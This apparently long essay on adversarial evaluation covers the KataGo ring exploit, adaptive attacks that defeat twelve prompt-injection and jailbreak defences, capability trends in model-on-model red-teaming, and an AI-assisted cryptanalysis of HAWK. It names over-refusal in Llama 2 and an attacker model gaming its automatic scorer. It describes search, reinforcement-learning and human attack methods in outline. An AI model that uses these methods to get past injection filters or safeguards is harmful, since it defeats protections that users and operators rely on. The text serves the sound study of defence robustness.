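A program that beats the world's best players at a game seems to have passed a much harder test than Tay did, because its opponents were trying to defeat it and Tay's intended users weren't.

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

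*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo played better than any human once it examined more than 128 positions per move. At 512 positions, its rating was over 600 points above the top human's, who would be expected to win only 2% or 3% of games against it.

Wang and colleagues reached this estimate through a chain of comparisons. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo. They note that 20 wins only establish a win rate of at least 83%. The estimate also relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C.

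KataGo is still very hard for humans to beat by normal play. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. People in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a success.

### The weak player that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. It could submit any position to KataGo's network but had no access to the network's internal values.

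The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from ending games early, and the attacker lost every game. So they trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the new attacker won by exploiting a different flaw.

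The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human amateur can easily see the danger and capture the small group first. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to the ring several times, as if going around the loop repeatedly, and so rates the ring as very safe.

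This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In a smaller sample of 50 games, it still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo also chose a losing move in each of five positions taken from games it had lost, even after examining a billion continuations per position.

Yet the attacker played Go at the level of a novice, ranking at about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public server. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It was at some disadvantage against humans because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

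Humans could copy the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else was running. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Playing normally, the best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is loose because the versions and playing conditions were different.

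### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions that Wu had picked by hand. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo with search, winning none of 400 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games.

Some of the same researchers later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), training new attackers against each defended program. The first defence was to train KataGo on more ring positions, as its later versions had been. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an attacker and the attacker then trained against KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which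 works mainly with local patterns, and Wu thought this might be why it misjudged large rings.

| Defended program | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
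| Same | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Same | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Original attacker after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

An attacker's win rate means little here without knowing how much the Go program searched. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions, so losing 81% of games at 512 is a real failure, although more search would have prevented most of those losses. More search helped much less against other attackers.

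The attack without a ring was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones that it seems able to win back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, a KataGo developer said this rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions. The same shape turns up in normal games and is usually harmless there, so KataGo may have learned to ignore the rule.

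The transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed to examine about 32,768 positions per move to play at the level of top humans. Even so, its 78% loss rate makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the flaw. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program when that program examined 512 positions per move, a high rate for a novice.

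All three defended programs did well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any *fixed* attack, and that the defences generally made new attacks harder to find. The KataGo developer explained that fixing one attack doesn't fix the rest because rings differ in size, in what they enclose and in how many empty points they touch, among other things, and KataGo doesn't apply enough of what it learns about one kind to the others. An attacker in training finds one or two weak spots and exploits them, so it reveals little about how many remain.

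Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks. Their program cut the attacker's success rate to 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues and trained no new attacker against their program. Earlier defences had passed similar static tests before new attackers beat them.

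The KataGo project switched to transformers in August 2026. It rates each new network by games against other KataGo networks and warns on its website that this may inflate the ratings slightly. These ratings can't show whether the ring flaw remains. Shin's match can't either, because Shin won the deciding game by playing safely for territory.

### Why strong opponents had missed the flaw

By 2022 KataGo had played about 57 million training games against itself, and many professionals had used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring flaw. Their attacker learned to exploit it in about one million games.

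Strong players hardly ever create the positions in which KataGo fails. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker played so badly from the start that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play makes the problem worse, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way gives the program little incentive to explore. If neither side can detect that a ring of stones is in danger, self-play won't teach the program to attack it.

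KataGo's usual opponents were skilled, but they were a weak test of KataGo because they weren't looking for its flaws. Professionals study moves that work against any good player, while the attacker's training rewarded whatever worked against KataGo, even moves that would lose to a beginner.

The attacker played a million games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from them, which is arguably unfair because a tournament opponent wouldn't get that chance. But anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, and Pelrine won without a computer's help during the games.

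How far the result applies beyond Go is less clear. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think robust systems should be easier to build for Go than for most tasks, because the programs are so far ahead of humans and an attacker can only make legal moves. That argument is reasonable, but experiments on one game can't settle the question.

### What records of ordinary use are good for

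For questions about ordinary users, records of ordinary use are better evidence than attacks. They show how often each kind of error happens when nobody is trying to make the system fail. The ring flaw hardly matters to a student who uses KataGo to review normal games. A mistake in a popular opening would matter more, and some Go programs play certain complicated openings badly. Ordinary games are a good way to find such mistakes.

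Measuring wrongful refusals also requires records of ordinary users. A nurse may have a good reason to ask a chatbot which dose of a drug is dangerous. A red team that sends only harmful requests can't measure how often the chatbot refuses legitimate ones like this, and it would give a perfect score to a filter that blocked every message.

The training in Tseng and colleagues' second defence made KataGo harder to exploit but worse at normal Go. When the nine-round version played the original KataGo, with both examining 4,096 positions per move, the original won 66% of the games. Only games against a normal opponent could reveal this decline.

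A record of ordinary use should state who the users were and when they used the system. If a company opens the system to a different group, as Microsoft did when it put Tay on Twitter, it should restart the count of uses from zero.

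## Twelve language-model defences tested again by stronger attackers

Each time KataGo's developers fixed one attack, the next one succeeded. Researchers who work on image classifiers already knew this pattern well. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a picture of a cat that a leading model recognised with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers have written almost 10,000 papers on this problem, many of them proposing defences.

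### Defences for image classifiers

An attacker usually finds a damaging change by calculating the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error, and following it step by step. A defence can stop this attack by making the gradient useless, but the damaging pictures still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues estimated it in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

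One defence randomly resized each picture. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to account for the randomness, and accuracy fell to zero. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleaned up each picture before classification, fell from 46% to 9%.

A third defence, thermometer encoding, recoded the pixel values and also trained the classifier on attacked pictures. Its accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, lower than the same training achieves without the recoding. In the designers' own tests, pictures made to fool a different classifier had already cut accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack, with full access to the defended classifier, had cut it only to 80%. Full access can't make an attacker weaker, so something was wrong with the direct attack.

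*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Designers had often taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and run it unchanged against their own, which made it a fixed attack rather than an adaptive one.

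Carlini describes a later case from a top security conference, in which a classifier scored 92% on ordinary pictures. When he ran the designers' own attack on it, accuracy rose to about 100%. The designers had an explanation for the increase, but when Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy dropped to 5%.

A few defences have held up against stronger attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists training on images altered by an attack, which helps but is hard to apply to large models, and defences with mathematical guarantees, which usually cover only very small changes to the input.

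### The twelve defences and their first tests

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had broken the image defences, thought testing was worse than it had been a decade earlier. Their team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published its retest of twelve defences in October 2025. The retest later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

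Three of the defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds wording that a program has tuned to block known jailbreaks.

Another three defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will resist new ones too. Four more (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate filters that look for attacks.

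The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from an injection.

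Most defences of this kind had been tested against either a list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to them. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. Data Sentinel's designers, by contrast, trained their detector with adaptive attackers in mind and tested it with some adaptive attacks of their own, and it caught almost all of them.

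### The attackers

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker in the retest, and they all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working, selects the best, and updates its method for producing the next batch.

- **Gradient attacks** calculate which changes to the text should help. This works less well than it does for pictures, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO.
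- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. The model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and training then favours whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the methods section of each defence's paper.
- **Search** keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model produce variations on them, with up to 800 queries per target. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, since a plain yes or no would give the search little to build on.
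- **People** entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part, in 40 challenges.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the whole model, see its answers and the probabilities behind them, or see only its answers. The gradient attack needs the whole model. The reinforcement-learning attacker's scores depended partly on the probability the model assigned to the wanted answer, and the search had access to a filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

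### The results

Eight of the twelve defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo. The table shows results for three of the four models used. Each cell gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, followed by that of the search. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a specially trained model that the other defences can also protect.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
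|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

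The other four did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and the gradient attack 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded 100% of the time against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to the attack the defence's designers had used.

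Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against the two simplest prompting defences rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with stronger ones. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the combination of defence and model that looked best. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 30% of the time with no defence, so the fixed attack alone was enough to show that Spotlighting did very little there.

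By contrast, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to it would have earned a perfect score. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and calls such low scores "cheaply earned". A static test should therefore always include the undefended model, because if the attack fails there too, the test can't show whether the defence works.

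GPT-5 Mini also held up best against the search, and Spotlighting seemed to help it, lowering the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger search budget would break it as well, but they didn't test this. PIGuard was the most resistant defence overall, but adding it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attack, though less than one might expect. On the fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked. With a full description, it soon found injections that took effect during the normal run but not during MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

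The contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 situations that both they and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds could try while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### What other teams found

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar result seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on two small models and got past each one more than 50% of the time. One filter flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other. The test was hard on the defences because the attacker had full access to both the model and the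 defence, and it was small, with only 100 cases. On one of the two models, the original attack had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence at all, so much of the increase in success rate there came from using a better attack, regardless of the defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the twelve defences, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each with the most successful adaptive attack. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and may still be overstated, because the researchers saved money by running the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, but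 ran the fixed attacks on all 420.

They also attribute the failures to the defences checking whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an attack, rather than whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection until it no longer looks suspicious and still get the same action.

Static tests can also favour the wrong defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist attacks. On one model, the method that did better in static tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%.

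Newer models resist attacks better, but the gap between first and later attempts remains. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios. Each attacker could see the results of its earlier attempts, but the defending model started afresh each time.

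| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, the success rate was still rising when the rounds ended.

Persistence alone could explain most of this increase. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, fifteen rounds would succeed about 14% of the time:

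1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

Jain and colleagues therefore compared two attackers on three of the scenarios, giving each fifteen tries. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while the one that couldn't won none. At least in those scenarios, adapting to the target mattered far more than trying again. The size of the increase over all 21 scenarios is less reliable, because the designers had adjusted them so that attacks could succeed gradually over several rounds.

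They also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 11.8% on the others. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* likewise found that different models are vulnerable to different attacks. A list of attacks collected from older models therefore tends to make a new model look safe.

Even the results of an adaptive test go out of date when the model changes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an adaptive search succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Claude Fable 5. After a minor update, the rate against Fable 5 rose to 8.19%. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from refusing to engage at all.

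### Why weak tests persist

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the test. Every defence faces the same attacks, so designers can compare their results with other people's. The result of an adaptive test depends on who did the attacking, so another team may get a different number.

Strong attacks on language models are also hard to build. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, but doubts that anyone can do the same for language models. No formula defines a harmful answer, and text doesn't allow the small, smooth changes that make pictures easy to attack. One well-known program sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of about twenty words or word fragments.

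While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker got a high score from the automatic scorer by repeating a phrase over and over, which didn't expose any real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore had to check the successful attacks by hand.

Adaptive attacks are becoming easier to automate. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated" and that somebody has to tailor each one, but in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack programs that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for the older programs. They need full access to the model, which a designer testing a defence normally has. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum standard for testing any defence, and a shortage of skilled attackers is now a weaker excuse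 for skipping such tests.

The remaining problem is that designers usually test their own defences. They know best where to look for weaknesses, but they also want the defence to work and can easily stop looking once a few attacks have failed. He et al. show how badly other defences did, then present a new one that keeps the success rates of six kinds of adaptive attack below 10%. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. But the designers of most of the thirteen image defences had run adaptive tests too, so people who didn't build the new defence still need to attack it.

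### Objections to the retest

The success rates are not a ranking of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues varied the tasks and attackers across defences, and they say the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also finds no basis for a general ranking, because testers give attackers different access and budgets. These differences don't weaken the main finding, which compares how each defence performed under weaker and stronger attacks. For the eight defences tested on AgentDojo, the fixed attack and the search were also run against the same models.

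Designers who reported exactly what they had tested could fairly object that they never claimed the defence would survive such an attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) accepts this about its own retests, which it calls harder than the original tests and "not a correction of the original papers". But a company that read "near zero" and assumed the figure covered attackers who adapt would still be misled.

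The attackers also had generous resources, though they often didn't need them. When the search beat Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, it typically took 14 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and, depending on the defence, 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. The feedback may have mattered more than the number of queries. The contestants could watch the agent read their instructions. Somebody who hides an instruction in a stranger's email normally can't, but may be able to practise on a private copy of the same product.

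Real services can also notice repeated attempts. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defending model kept no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% when it did. A test in which only the attacker can learn from earlier rounds is realistic if attackers can keep opening new sessions, but too pessimistic if the service keeps track of its users.

The most practical objection is that a defence that experts can break may still stop amateurs. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for this. Their contest offers some support, since it measured the success rate across all submissions, including those from inexperienced people. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an average contestant would have needed almost 30 times as many tries. But on one version of GPT-5, the rate rose slightly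 with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. With PromptGuard it rose on most models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so these rates probably depend a lot on who entered each challenge.

Amateurs can also copy a working attack once an expert publishes it. Jain and colleagues' replays worked about two times in three on the original target. Protection against amateurs therefore lasts only as long as nobody shares an attack or the defender fixes each one quickly.

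### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, an important group of defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't add a new action to the plan, so in most of the chosen tasks the attack would certainly have failed. The twelve defeats are therefore not evidence that every possible defence fails. The drawback of these systems is that an agent often can't plan a task properly until it has read the material.

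Out-of-band defences haven't yet passed a test as hard as the one given to the twelve defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that some designers have attacked their own systems, and that CaMeL's designers demonstrated ways around theirs. But no independent team has yet tested the whole group against a standard set of adaptive attacks. Fixed rules are harder to fool than a probabilistic filter, so an attacker would have to look for harmful actions that the rules allow.

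In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison doubts that reliable ways to detect injections will arrive soon. He recommends a rule from Meta based on the assumption that some injections will get through. Under this rule, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating with the outside world.

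## When attackers become more capable: 600 model pairings and the HAWK signature scheme

The attackers that beat the twelve defences were strong by the standards of 2025. Anyone who relies on a safety result for more than a few months also has to consider attackers that don't exist yet. Since many attacks now come from AI models, researchers can get some idea of what a better attacker would do by swapping one model for another.

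In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had 22 open models attack 29 targets, for a total of over 600 pairs. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3, which served only as a target. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and they call the difference in ability between attacker and target the capability gap.

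Panfilov and colleagues ran four published attack programs on 50 harmful requests. In each attack, the attacking model wrote a message meant to draw out a harmful answer, the target replied, and a judge scored the reply to help the attacker improve its next message. An attack on a request succeeded if any of up to 25 attempts got a harmful answer, and for each pair of attacker and target they kept the best program's result. They also retrained the attacking models to remove their safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack would look like a weak attacker.

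More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's success rate, averaged over the targets, rose almost linearly with its test score. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, though a correlation can't establish that.

More capable models were also harder to break. The best attacker scored 62% on MMLU-Pro. The highest attack success rate declined gradually as targets approached that score and fell steeply once they passed it.

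### What the curve predicts

Percentages are awkward for comparing abilities, because going from 94% to 99% is a much bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score p with the logit function,

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

which is 0 at 50%, about 2 at 88% and about −2 at 12%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For each target they fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate. The median line is

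logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Take a target that answers half the test questions correctly, so that its own logit is zero.

| Attacker's test score | Gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2 | 1.4% |
| 27% | −1 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 31.2% |
| 73% | +1 | 71.9% |
| 88% | +2 | 93.5% |

A red team with the ability in the top row would correctly report a success rate of about 1%. That figure would be useless for predicting what a strong attacker could do, because an attacker with the ability in the bottom row would succeed against the same model more than 90% of the time.

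In principle, the red team could have predicted the 93.5% from its own 1.4% if it knew the slope of the curve and both attackers' scores. But an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would usually succeed once or not at all in 50 requests. One success in 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to about 11%, and on the curve that range corresponds to predicted rates of 34% to 99% for the stronger attacker.

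The last two rows of the table also go beyond the data, because no attacker in the study scored above 62%. Even the strongest attacker could have a gap of +2 only against a target that scored about 18% or less. Panfilov and colleagues did check the other end of the range, where targets are more capable than attackers. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of models closely matched the results for leading closed models that were not used to fit it and were all more capable than any attacker.

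### Human red teams and open models

If the curve holds, human red teams will succeed less often as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red teamer as an attacker who scores 89.8%. The curve predicts 31% success against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and under 1% against one that scores 99%. A company might mistake this decline for better safeguards, even though an attacking model as capable as the target would still succeed about a third of the time.

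This forecast depends on reducing a person to one test score. It is also sensitive to small errors near the top of the scale, where going from 95% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. There was little sign of the decline in 2025, when people still beat every challenge in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

The curve also implies that each stronger open model makes old results out of date. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Suppose a company builds a product on a model that scores 62% and tests it with attacks from the best open model available, which also scores 62%. The curve predicts an attack success rate of 31%. If a later open model scores 80%, the prediction rises to 68%, even though the product hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore want developers to retest systems already in use whenever a much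 stronger open model comes out.

Developers can get some warning of stronger attacks by using the best closed model as the attacker in their tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's testing, estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Such tests would therefore show roughly what the public will be able to do with open models half a year later.

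### Models and attackers that do not fit

Four of the 29 targets were far more robust than their test scores would predict, even against much more capable attackers. These were the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, the earliest Llama models in the study, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from the median curve. Llama 2 often refuses even harmless requests, which may explain its resistance. Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. So a developer can make a model more robust than its capability suggests, sometimes by making it less useful.

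The curve also depends on the four attack programs. A better program shifts it, letting an attacker succeed despite a larger disadvantage in ability. A person would carry a discovery over from one harmful request to the next, but none of the four programs does. They also leave out gradient attacks, which hardly depend on how well the attacker would score on an exam.

The novice-level attacker that beat KataGo is the clearest warning against trusting the low end of the curve, because it had learned to beat one program and nothing else. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their method might miss such an attacker, but point out that models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who releases new models often, but not for one whose model stays in use while somebody trains an attacker against it.

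### Does ability make a model robust?

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no link between a model's ability and its robustness, with ability accounting for 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between a target's test score and the highest attack success rate against it, with an R² of 0.83 after they left out the four Llama models.

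One possible reason is that the Institute mostly tests leading models, which differ less in ability than a collection that includes very small ones. A narrower range lowers R² even if the underlying relationship is the same. But for R² to fall from 0.83 to 0.097, the spread in ability would have to shrink to about a seventh of its size. The Institute's report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and ability rose a lot over that period. Unless the comparison used only a few similar models, the narrower range probably explains only part of the difference.

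The attackers also differed. All of Panfilov and colleagues' attackers scored 62% or less, so the most capable targets always faced attackers weaker than themselves. The Institute uses human experts, who found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. On the curve, an attacker two units ahead of the target succeeds 93.5% of the time, and one four units ahead succeeds 99.8% of the time. Against attackers that strong, differences in the targets' ability would barely affect the success rates.

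The most likely explanation is that robustness depends heavily on how much work the developer put into safeguards. In Panfilov and colleagues' collection, more capable models tended to be newer and may also have had better safety training, in which case the effects of both would be attributed to capability. The Institute's experts tested two models released six months apart and needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Six months' growth in capability seems far too little to account for that difference.

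The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The slope of 1.73 comes from changing the attacker while keeping the target the same, so it measures what a more capable attacker gains. The Institute's result casts doubt only on the claim that a more capable *target* is safer, which comes from comparing targets whose safeguards also differ.

The warning about open models is therefore the better supported of the two consequences, because it depends only on attackers improving. The prediction that human red teams will fail depends on targets becoming robust simply by becoming more capable, which may not happen.

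### A signature scheme under expert review

Cryptography offers a simpler case, since a published scheme stays the same while its attackers become more capable. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a browser, for example, check that a website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. They entered it in a competition that NIST, the US standards institute, opened in 2022.

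The competition followed Kerckhoffs's principle, with NIST publishing every design and inviting anyone to attack it. HAWK got through the first round in October 2024, after "over a year of evaluation" (Moody, 2024, *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*). Eighteen months later, it was one of nine designs that advanced to the third round (NIST, 2026, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

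NIST had not declared HAWK secure. In a May 2026 report, quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), it praised the scheme's performance but asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem on which its security depended, and the weakness turned out to be in that problem.

HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designers started with a highly structured lattice and hid it with a transformation. To recover a key, an attacker must recognise that the hidden lattice and the original are the same shape seen in different ways.

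In 2025 the cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, showed that an extra symmetry in this lattice would make the attacker's problem about half as large. They didn't know of any such symmetry that an attacker could find, so their result did not yet threaten HAWK.

### Sixty hours of work

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and he mostly advised it on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

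Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

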